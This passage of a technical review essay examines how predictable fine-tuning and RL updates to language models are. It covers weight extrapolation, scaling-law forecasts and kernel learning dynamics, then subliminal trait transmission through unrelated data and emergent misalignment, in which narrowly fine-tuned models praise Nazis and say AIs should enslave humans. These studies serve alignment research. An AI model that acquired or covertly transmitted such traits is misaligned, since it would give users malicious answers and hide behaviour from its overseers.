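Wang and colleagues reject the idea that the paths are straight because the updates are small, which is how advocates of the argument from small changes would naturally explain them. Weights that had changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on a competition maths exam fell from 42% to 32%, but the paths stayed about as straight. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent made little difference either.

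They think the main cause is noise in the reward. RLVR typically gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalises good steps in failed solutions and rewards bad steps in successful ones. Over many answers, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that are common in successful answers. The signal for rare patterns is too weak to stand out from the noise, so training keeps strengthening the same few patterns.

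Such a drift can emerge even when each gradient is only weakly aligned with it. Wang and colleagues found that individual gradients had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the main direction of the update. If each step has length 1, has a cosine of exactly 0.03 with that direction, and is otherwise random, then after n steps the drift has length 0.03n and the accumulated noise has length of about √n. The drift is about a fifth as long as the whole update after 50 steps and about 70% as long after 1,100. Because the noise points in many directions, it can give the update full rank even when a single direction accounts for most of what the model has learned.

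This also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that projecting onto one direction gave better forecasts than extrapolating every weight separately. The projection discards most of the noise, which extrapolation would otherwise magnify.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell again when they added too much. Noise therefore seems to contribute to RLVR's higher R², but adding it to SFT closed only about half of the gap to the 0.7 typical of RLVR.

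Their mathematical account also relies on small changes more than their experiments suggest. It says that the RL gradient is approximately

√(p/(1 − p))·v

where p is the model's success rate and v is the average gradient of log-probability over the starting model's correct answers. Since v is fixed, training keeps moving the same way. But the theorem assumes the lazy regime, and its bound on the error grows with the distance from the starting model. The experiments show that a change of a few percent in a weight is compatible with a straight path. They do not show that the model could have moved any distance and stayed on it.

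If the theorem described real runs well, a developer could calculate v before RL began and know the direction of the run. This would be a much stronger result than extrapolation. The forecasts described so far all take their direction from checkpoints of the run itself, so they don't test whether this is possible.

Straight-line extrapolations work only while training goes on as before. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the first 300 steps, performance peaked at about step 900 and then declined. They then alternated between 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, which let them correct the direction regularly. This reached 38% on the maths exam after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in ordinary training. They also found that the weights stopped following straight lines near entropy collapse, when a model's answers lose most of their variety. Extrapolating a straight line cannot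 predict this kind of failure, which is what a developer would most like to be warned about. The weights' departure from the line might serve as a warning if it comes early enough, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether it comes before the collapse.

### Forecasting scores instead of parameters

A developer who only wants to know how good a model will become can ignore the parameters and extrapolate its score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the success rate R after an amount of compute C as

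R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, for example, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 80%.

Fitting this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an RL run on an eight-billion-parameter model closely predicted the score at 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

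The forecasts depend on a stable training recipe, and small details of the recipe can move the ceiling. In one recipe, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Runs with larger batches improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Developers can measure such effects with short runs, but they can't learn the causes from the curve.

The forecasts also apply to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this test because performance on outside benchmarks may not follow a predictable curve. Some runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

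*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* extends the method to other subjects. It fits curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continues both runs to step 350, which takes nearly twice the compute. The maths forecasts were reliable, but those for coding and planning were less so. One run kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute, while the other levelled off. Over the first 200 steps, the curves for these two outcomes were often nearly indistinguishable, so a developer could not have predicted from the early scores which to expect.

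### Pretraining as a comparison

Pretraining changes a model far more than RL does, but its loss is easier to forecast. Developers usually fit a scaling law such as

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where L∞ is the lowest loss that the method could reach with unlimited compute. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above that limit.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a curve fitted to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute accurately predicted its final loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The longest RL forecast by Khatri and colleagues covers less than a threefold increase in compute.

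The comparison is not entirely fair to post-training, because pretraining loss is averaged over a very large number of tokens and is therefore smoother than a success rate on a thousand problems. The methods also differ. The pretraining forecast used a series of smaller models, each trained separately, while the RL forecasts continue an existing run. A closer comparison would predict a large model's RL results from RL runs on much smaller models. Khatri and colleagues leave such scaling laws to future work. They describe scaling RL as "more art than science" and hope to bring it closer to the predictability of pretraining.

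A developer can therefore predict an average score even when the parameter change is not small. But many details may remain unpredictable even when the average is predictable. In the hidden-sensitivity experiment, for example, two models with almost the same loss often predicted different next tokens.

Post-training may be predictable in a different way from pretraining. Scaling laws for pretraining predict one number, whereas Wei and colleagues predict a complete set of weights, which a developer can run and test on any question. If the predicted weights behave like the real ones, they could be much more useful for studying behaviour that no benchmark covers. So far, researchers have mostly compared the two on benchmark scores.

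Late pretraining may share some of this advantage. *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (Fort et al., 2020) tracked the neural tangent kernel of image classifiers trained from scratch. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data and more slowly after that. A linear approximation built after this early phase would start from features that training had already formed, as one built at the start of fine-tuning does. If language models behave similarly, linear approximations may become more accurate early in pretraining, rather than only when post-training begins. The experiments used small image models, so extending the result to language models is tentative.

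Simon and colleagues base their case for a theory of deep learning on simplified models that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings, and patterns that recur across different systems. Their case also does not rest on small parameter changes, and none of this evidence is specific to fine-tuning. The training process they describe starts from random parameters.

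Simon and colleagues class scaling laws as empirical laws, alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict where planets would be long before Newton explained why the laws hold. The straight paths in RL are similar, since the best forecasts come from fitting a line and the explanations for the line are still incomplete. Simon and colleagues consider predicting scaling laws an open problem in the field. They want to derive the curve from the data and the training process instead of fitting it to earlier runs.

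### Whether updates stay small as training grows

The argument from small changes also depends on post-training continuing to change models only a little, but developers have been using much more compute for it. According to figures that Khatri and colleagues collected in 2025, the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Ten times as much RL compute for R1-Zero would have been more than a third of its pretraining compute.

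Developers can use more compute without making the update proportionally larger, because they can spend it on longer answers, more answers per step or a bigger model, none of which adds training steps. The 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 steps with batches of 2,048 prompts. Most of the compute in such a run can go into generating text, and a larger batch may make the update smaller by averaging out some of the noise.

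More steps tend to move the model further. If the parameters drift in a straight line, ten times as many steps take them ten times as far, whereas purely random movement would take them only about three times as far. Regular drift helps extrapolation, but it also means that the update keeps growing as long as training continues in the same way. With ten times as many steps, the bound by Chizat and colleagues on the error of the linear approximation would become a hundred times looser.

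The few long runs with public weights are not enough to determine how much this matters. The long training of ProRL-v2 changed most of its stored weights, but that is weak evidence of how large the changes were. Nguyen and colleagues saw the linear approximation begin to fail in longer training, but in a model with only three billion parameters.

There is no comparable evidence about the most capable models. The extrapolation studies use open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested models above 100 billion parameters, or RL that uses a learned reward instead of an automatic check. The companies with the largest RL budgets mostly keep their weights private, so outside researchers cannot measure how far those runs move the parameters or whether the paths are straight.

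## Predicting behaviour on untrained inputs from first-order theory

The argument's third premise concerns inputs quite different from those used in training, so good forecasts on similar problems provide little evidence about it. Its best support comes from first-order theory, because kernel values show which other inputs a small training step will affect, and in which direction, even if a person would see no connection.

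### How training on one answer affects others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how a gradient step on one example changes a model's probabilities on another. For a single token, the change is

Δ log π(x) ≈ −η · A(x) · K(x, x′) · G(x′)

Here x′ is the training input, x is the input of interest, and π(x) lists the model's probabilities for every possible token. G is the gap between the model's probabilities on x′ and the target, and it sets the direction of the update. K is the kernel, now a table with a value for each pair of logits, and it determines how the update on x′ changes the logits on x. A converts these logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The error grows with the square of the learning rate.

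For example, a handwritten 4 looks somewhat like a 9, so the kernel value between them is large. Training a classifier on a 4 therefore also raises the probability that it labels a 9 as a 4.

The formula implies that SFT pushes up the probabilities of answers outside the training data that are similar to the training answer according to the kernel, and pushes down the rest because probabilities must add up to one. Ren and Sutherland looked for both effects in Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of answers to 500 of the questions.

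Rewordings of the training answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while random shuffles of its words became less likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland attribute the reversal to G shrinking as the model learns. But G multiplies both pressures, so its size alone can't explain why the balance between them changes.

During fine-tuning, the model also became steadily more likely to answer a question with the correct answer to a different training question. This may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers a question with facts or phrases from an unrelated training example.

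These predictions concern the direction of changes rather than their size. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel. They confirmed this directly in a small digit classifier, where the ranking of influences stabilised after the early epochs even though the kernel's size kept changing. For language models, the kernel required too much computation to calculate directly, so they inferred a lower bound on its size from the changes in log-probability. That check is less independent because it relies on the same behaviour the theory is meant to explain.

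Similarity under the kernel can also differ from similarity as a person would judge it. When a model was trained on an answer that ChatGPT had reworded, the likelihood of other text by ChatGPT rose more than that of the original answer. A researcher who judged similarity by meaning would have wrongly predicted that the original answer would gain more.

### The squeezing effect

The formula is more informative about DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Researchers had noticed that long DPO training often makes both kinds of answer less likely, but they didn't know where the lost probability went.

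Suppose a model chooses between four answers, each with its own freely adjustable logit. A gradient step of size 1 against answer D lowers D's logit by one minus D's probability. It raises each other logit by that answer's own probability, so the most likely of the other three answers gets the largest increase.

| Answer | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.3% |
| B | 10% | 5.5% |
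| C | 9% | 4.9% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D had almost no probability to lose, yet B and C lost nearly half of theirs to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. If D had started at 50%, A at 30%, and B and C at 10% each, the same step would have raised the probabilities of A, B and C.

In the DPO experiments, almost every tracked answer became less likely. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This may be why models sometimes repeat themselves after too much DPO, since the most likely tokens need not form a good answer.

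The theory also suggested a seemingly counterproductive remedy, which is to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO does less damage. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Because the analysis came before the method, this result is better evidence for the theory than an explanation of known results would be.

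The squeezing effect is another reason to train on a model's own answers, since the model usually assigns them high probability. But the original analysis assumes fixed training answers, so it does not directly cover most RL. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The paper uses a simplified model to derive a score meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

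### How unrelated data can transmit a trait

A more surprising prediction concerns training data seemingly unrelated to the behaviour they change. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. Training on code and written-out reasoning had similar effects.

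Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which the teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss. If the student then takes a small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, the student's value of that loss cannot rise, to first order, whatever inputs it trains on.

The proof is short for squared error. Let δ be the teacher's update, and let J contain the gradients of the outputs that the student trains on. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, so the student's step is

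Δ = ηJᵀJδ, and therefore ⟨Δ, δ⟩ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves against the teacher's update. Since that update pointed down the teacher's loss, the student's step cannot point up it.

A linear model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the starting parameters matter. Suppose its preference for owls is b, its number output is a + 0.1b, and both parameters start at zero. Raising b to 1 in the teacher also raises the teacher's number output to 0.1. Training a student to match that output raises its a by 0.1η and its b by 0.01η, so its preference for owls increases slightly.

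If the number output were a − 0.1b instead, the teacher's number output would fall to −0.1. The student would lower a but still raise b by 0.01η. The kernel value linking owls to numbers acts once in the teacher and once in the student, so its sign cancels. But if the teacher's number output were a + 0.1b and the student's were a − 0.1b, the student would lower b and move away from the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same structure for neural networks, with two kernels that form a square if the models share their starting parameters.

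The guarantee covers the direction of the effect but not its size, so the student might learn almost nothing. It also applies only to the teacher's loss as a whole, so if the teacher learned two traits at once, the student could move towards one and slightly away from the other while still reducing the combined loss.

### Subliminal learning beyond one step

Real students take thousands of steps, and their teachers may be far from the starting parameters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers the student's first update and does not guarantee that later updates stay aligned with the teacher's.

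In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied longer training. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using ten outputs and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started with the same parameters and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

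Each step toward matching the teacher's extra outputs also tended to improve digit classification slightly. The cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. So in this small network, a first-order effect explains nearly all the transfer, even over many steps.

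The experiments with language models go further beyond the theorem. A teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so there is no teacher update for the theorem to describe. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias parameter, so a prompted teacher may behave roughly like one with a small update.

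Blank and colleagues also used the starting model to predict which traits would transfer. They added the vector for each of 16 animals to the model's activations and measured how much its preferences changed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation between this change and what students later learned was 0.75, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar correlation in a small Pythia model, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher itself expressed the preference.

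The theorem also covers plain gradient descent, whereas students usually train with Adam, which rescales the steps, so the inner product in the proof may not be positive. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transmit traits, and that transmission occurred only with low-rank adapters. Tang and colleagues did get transmission with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, using a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) also reports transmission under full fine-tuning. The earlier failures therefore seem to reflect training settings rather than a basic limit.

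The size of the effect depends heavily on the data, even though the guarantee holds for any inputs. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to rare tokens on which teachers with different biases would disagree. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Traits can also spread without a student model copying any outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained with GRPO on its own answers and acquired a judge model's hidden trait through the judge's scores alone.

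### When the starting parameters differ

Cloud and colleagues found that transmission generally failed between models with different starting parameters. The theorem gives a condition under which the student cannot move away from the teacher. Without that condition, the student could move either way, so the theorem does not imply that transmission will fail.

Tang and colleagues tested this with hundreds of combinations of training settings. They counted a run as successful if the student assigned the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. The table shows the share of successful runs and their median increase in probability over a matched control, in percentage points. "Different data" means a different order of the same data for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo.

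| Teacher and student | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The initial weights here are the random weights at the start of pretraining. Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because two models with the same initial weights no longer have the same parameters after pretraining on different data. Transmission was much stronger in the first row, which is consistent with the theorem, but it occurred more often than chance in every row.

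This may be partly because pretraining on similar text gives different models similar associations. In the toy example, a teacher can pass on the trait to a student if both link owls positively to the same numbers, even if the links differ in strength. Number frequencies also carried some of the signal. When Tang and colleagues trained students on random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

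Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also found in *Learning Through Noise* that, for a trait to spread in the digit experiment, the two models need compatible output layers but not closely matched initial parameters. So although shared starting parameters are sufficient for the first-order guarantee, a trait can spread without them.

### Why small updates can have side effects

A student model can acquire a trait from unrelated data because the same parameters affect both the trait and the model's outputs on that data. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs, which the paper calls spillover.

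Their proof uses the tangent space, the set of all linear combinations of the starting model's gradients on the fine-tuning examples. A lazy model's parameters move almost entirely within this space. Let γ be the smallest root-mean-square change in outputs on some other set of inputs that a unit step within this space can produce. If γ is large, every way of fitting the examples within this space also changes the outputs on those other inputs.

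Let r₀ be the list of errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and let σ be the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a one-unit move can produce. The parameters must then move at least ‖r₀‖/σ to fit the examples. For a model that is exactly linear in its parameters,

root-mean-square spillover ≥ γ‖r₀‖/σ

The same bound holds up to a constant factor for nonlinear models if training uses gradient descent on squared error and fits the examples exactly. The gradients on the examples must point in sufficiently independent directions and change smoothly near the starting parameters. The initial errors must be small enough, relative to γ and the curvature, for training to be lazy. The theorem does not require infinite width or a particular architecture.

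Keeping the update small reduces side effects on other inputs, but it can reduce the intended change by the same proportion. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs a on the training example and 0.5a + b on another input. Using gradient descent to raise the first output by 1 leaves b unchanged, so the second output rises by 0.5. A penalty on distance from the original parameters might halve the change in a, but then the first output rises by only 0.5 and the second by 0.25.

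Training could avoid the side effect by raising a by 1 and lowering b by 0.5, which leaves the second output unchanged. This update is about 12% longer than the original. Gradient descent will not produce it from the training example alone, because that example's output does not depend on b. Training would also have to include the second input, with its old output as the target, or otherwise restrict the direction of the update.

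Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with a linear model, a two-layer network and a small model with one attention layer. They trained each model on two groups of inputs, then fine-tuned it on new labels for a few inputs from the first group and measured changes on the second group. Each group's inputs lay close to a six-dimensional space, and the researchers varied how many of those dimensions the groups shared.

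With 32 fine-tuning examples, sharing all six dimensions instead of none raised the mean squared spillover from 0.003 to 0.156 in the linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model. Penalising distance from the starting parameters in the attention model made the parameters move much less, but large overlap still caused large spillover.

In another test, the researchers moved the second group further from the fine-tuning examples by making its inputs larger, and spillover increased. Distance between inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will have side effects, though the increase is less surprising given that, in a linear model, doubling an input doubles the effect of any parameter change on it.

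These experiments support the mechanism, but they used Adam rather than the gradient descent assumed in the theorem, and none involved a large language model. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on spillover. With more examples, the tangent space has more directions, and γ is likely to shrink because a single direction with little effect is enough to make it small. The bound can then be close to zero even if real spillover is large. Spillover can also be good as well as bad, since it includes cases where training on some maths problems improves a model's answers to others.

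Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. To test this, researchers would have to measure the overlap in language models that show emergent misalignment.

### Predictions that depend on the starting model

All these predictions depend on gradients that a researcher has to measure in the starting model. In the toy example of subliminal learning, changing one sign in the student reversed the prediction.

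Tang and colleagues repeated their experiment with pretraining checkpoints of small Pythia models, using the same checkpoint for teacher and student. Teachers from early checkpoints learned the preference almost perfectly but transmitted little of it. Transmission rose sharply later in pretraining, at a different point in each model.

When teachers and students came from different checkpoints, the strength of transmission was close to the product of one number for the teacher and another for the student, with a correction for how close together the checkpoints were. This rule explained 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit, but researchers have to run the distillation experiments to find the numbers, which can differ between traits.

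A researcher also has to choose which behaviour to predict. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, so the kernel can be computed for only a tiny fraction of them. In the DPO experiments, nearly every kind of answer that Ren and Sutherland had chosen to track became less likely. They found where the probability had gone only by looking at the model's most probable tokens, as the squeezing effect suggested.

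*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a transmitted preference often weakened or vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in fine-tuning. A developer who computed the kernel only under the test prompt could therefore miss a trait that would appear under the fine-tuning prompt.

Before training, a developer could collect a million questions, estimate how strongly each is linked to the fine-tuning data, and examine the strongest links. Wang and colleagues already use a similar ranking to choose training data. This search could reveal connections that a person would not guess, such as the hidden similarity between texts written by ChatGPT. It would miss a harmful behaviour if none of the questions triggered it.

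## Small updates that change behaviour broadly

In 2025, researchers reported an effect they had found by accident. Models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of flawed computer code began to praise Nazis and say that AIs should enslave humans. A later version of the experiment produced the effect with only a single rank-one adapter. These results are a strong counterexample to the idea that a small update must have a small or foreseeable effect.

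### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. One of the resulting models rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so the researchers began to test it. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but some of its answers to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, were malicious.

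They named this effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the prompts in one set and 5.9% in a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions in the smaller set were picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of how common the effect was.

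In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, the founder of Truthful AI, describes several controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for and given a reason for wanting. A jailbroken model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes another experiment, in which models wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt and became misaligned only when it was present.

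In the control where users asked for insecure code, the answers contained much the same code, so the code's flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The effect depended on the combination of request and answer, which made the assistant look either helpful or malicious.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list that included the real ones. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the announcement, which says respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that when a commenter called the outcome unsurprising, Evans replied that the surveyed researchers had not known the results and had not expected them. The survey shows that expert intuition failed here. Nobody had tried a calculation from the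 starting model's gradients, so it is unknown whether that would have failed too.

The effect also varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in only one of the two runs.

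### A single rank-one adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for simpler cases. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a problem so they can study it. They replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the insecure-code models.

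They also found that a single rank-one adapter was enough to make a model misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on the financial advice. On a square weight matrix with 5,120 rows, the width of this model's internal signals, such an adapter has 10,240 trained numbers, less than a millionth of the model's total.

The update may be larger by other measures. Rao and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 256, as earlier work did, but by only 2 for their rank-32 adapters. With a large multiplier, a few small parameters can change the weights a lot. The experiment therefore shows that an update with very low rank and very few parameters can change behaviour broadly, but not that an update with a tiny norm can. The KL divergence on the test questions cannot have been tiny, because the answers changed so much.

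Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the change inside the trained models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their method, as Li, Dai and colleagues explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), averages differences in a misaligned model's activations to obtain one direction. Misalignment increases when this direction is added to a model's activations and decreases when it is removed. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested that misalignment has a common internal form.

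Li and colleagues found that the directions associated with misalignment are similar across only some datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. Removing a direction found in one misaligned model could therefore make another model more misaligned.

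### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code, so each step of training on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data just as well by being malicious only when it writes code. But every training example comes from that narrow task, so nothing in the data trains the model to stay well-meaning elsewhere.

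A linear example shows why gradient descent might change behaviour broadly. Suppose a model's tendency to write bad code is 3g + c, where g is a general trait and c affects only code, and its tendency to give harmful advice is 3g. Both parameters start at zero. If gradient descent raises the tendency to write bad code by 1, it ends at g = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so the tendency to give harmful advice rises by 0.9. Setting c = 1 and keeping g = 0 would confine the change to code, but that update is about three times as long. A penalty on distance from the starting model would therefore favour the broad change.

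There is some evidence that real models work this way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a later paper by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment was a more efficient and more stable solution than misalignment limited to one subject. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial data, but none produced a model that learned the task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

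This explanation works only if the starting model already has something like g. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference in each of four subjects, including code and medicine. The directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

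Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This cut the rate of misaligned answers after training from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that narrow training can produce broad misalignment by using a representation already in the original model.

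This evidence comes from only one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on. Waiting until after fine-tuning to remove them eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to express it, or removal works less well at that stage.

The directions were much easier to find in the activations than in the weights. Nadaf used a simple method to translate them into weight changes, but these changes made up only 0.3% of the published models' updates, and subtracting them did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also built a set of directions from the weight updates of misaligned models. A behavioural loss curved about seven times as much along these directions as along random ones, so a small weight change along them has an unusually large effect.

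### Gradual changes that look sudden

Turner and colleagues also reported an abrupt change during training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the rank-one adapters learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps, and the transition appeared in both the parameters and the behaviour. If training can change a model suddenly, measurements from early in a run might be of little use for predicting the rest of it.

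Rao and colleagues looked for this transition in their own rank-one run. They took an adapter vector v at step t and compared the path before and after it:

cosine between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. It spiked at around step 200 when the researchers first trained the model on risky advice, but not when they later retrained it on safe advice and then on risky advice again. They found no link between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers. However, in the text they compare the spike in the rank-one run with misalignment rates from a rank-32 run, which is weak evidence that the spike and the misalignment rate are unrelated.

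Evans describes a more gradual process. Truthful AI tracked the log-probabilities of misaligned answers and of insecure code during training, and both rose steadily. The gap between models trained on insecure and secure code appeared very early. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, conclude that misalignment appears late, after the model has mostly learned the task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could stop training before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the improvement on the task.

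Both descriptions could be right, because the two teams measured different things. Schreiber and Goldstein measured when the harm became statistically significant in a sample of 720 answers. A smaller effect could have been growing well before that point. If so, early stopping would keep misaligned answers rare without preventing the underlying change.

Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −10 and rise by 0.02 at every step. After 200 steps, the probability is 0.25%, or about one answer in 400. It then reaches 12% at step 400, 50% at step 500 and 88% at step 600. A researcher who sampled 400 answers at each checkpoint would see almost no misaligned answers for the first 200 steps and a large increase between steps 400 and 600. If the model always gave its most likely answer, the change would happen in a single step.

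The scoring can exaggerate this further. In the usual test, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and a reasonably coherent answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. Nadaf found that the judge model used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often it gave one particular score. A slight change in tone could move many answers across the threshold.

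A sudden rise in misaligned answers is therefore compatible with outputs that are linear in the parameters. A jump in the adapter's own parameters needs a different explanation, which may be the way the adapter is built. Suppose an adapter adds the weight a·b, where a and b both start at 0.01, and training pushes this weight upwards with constant force. Each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the weight grows exponentially and takes as long to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 1. The weight would rise at a constant rate if training changed it directly. So the model can be exactly linear in its weights even though the adapter seems to change very little at first and then rapidly.

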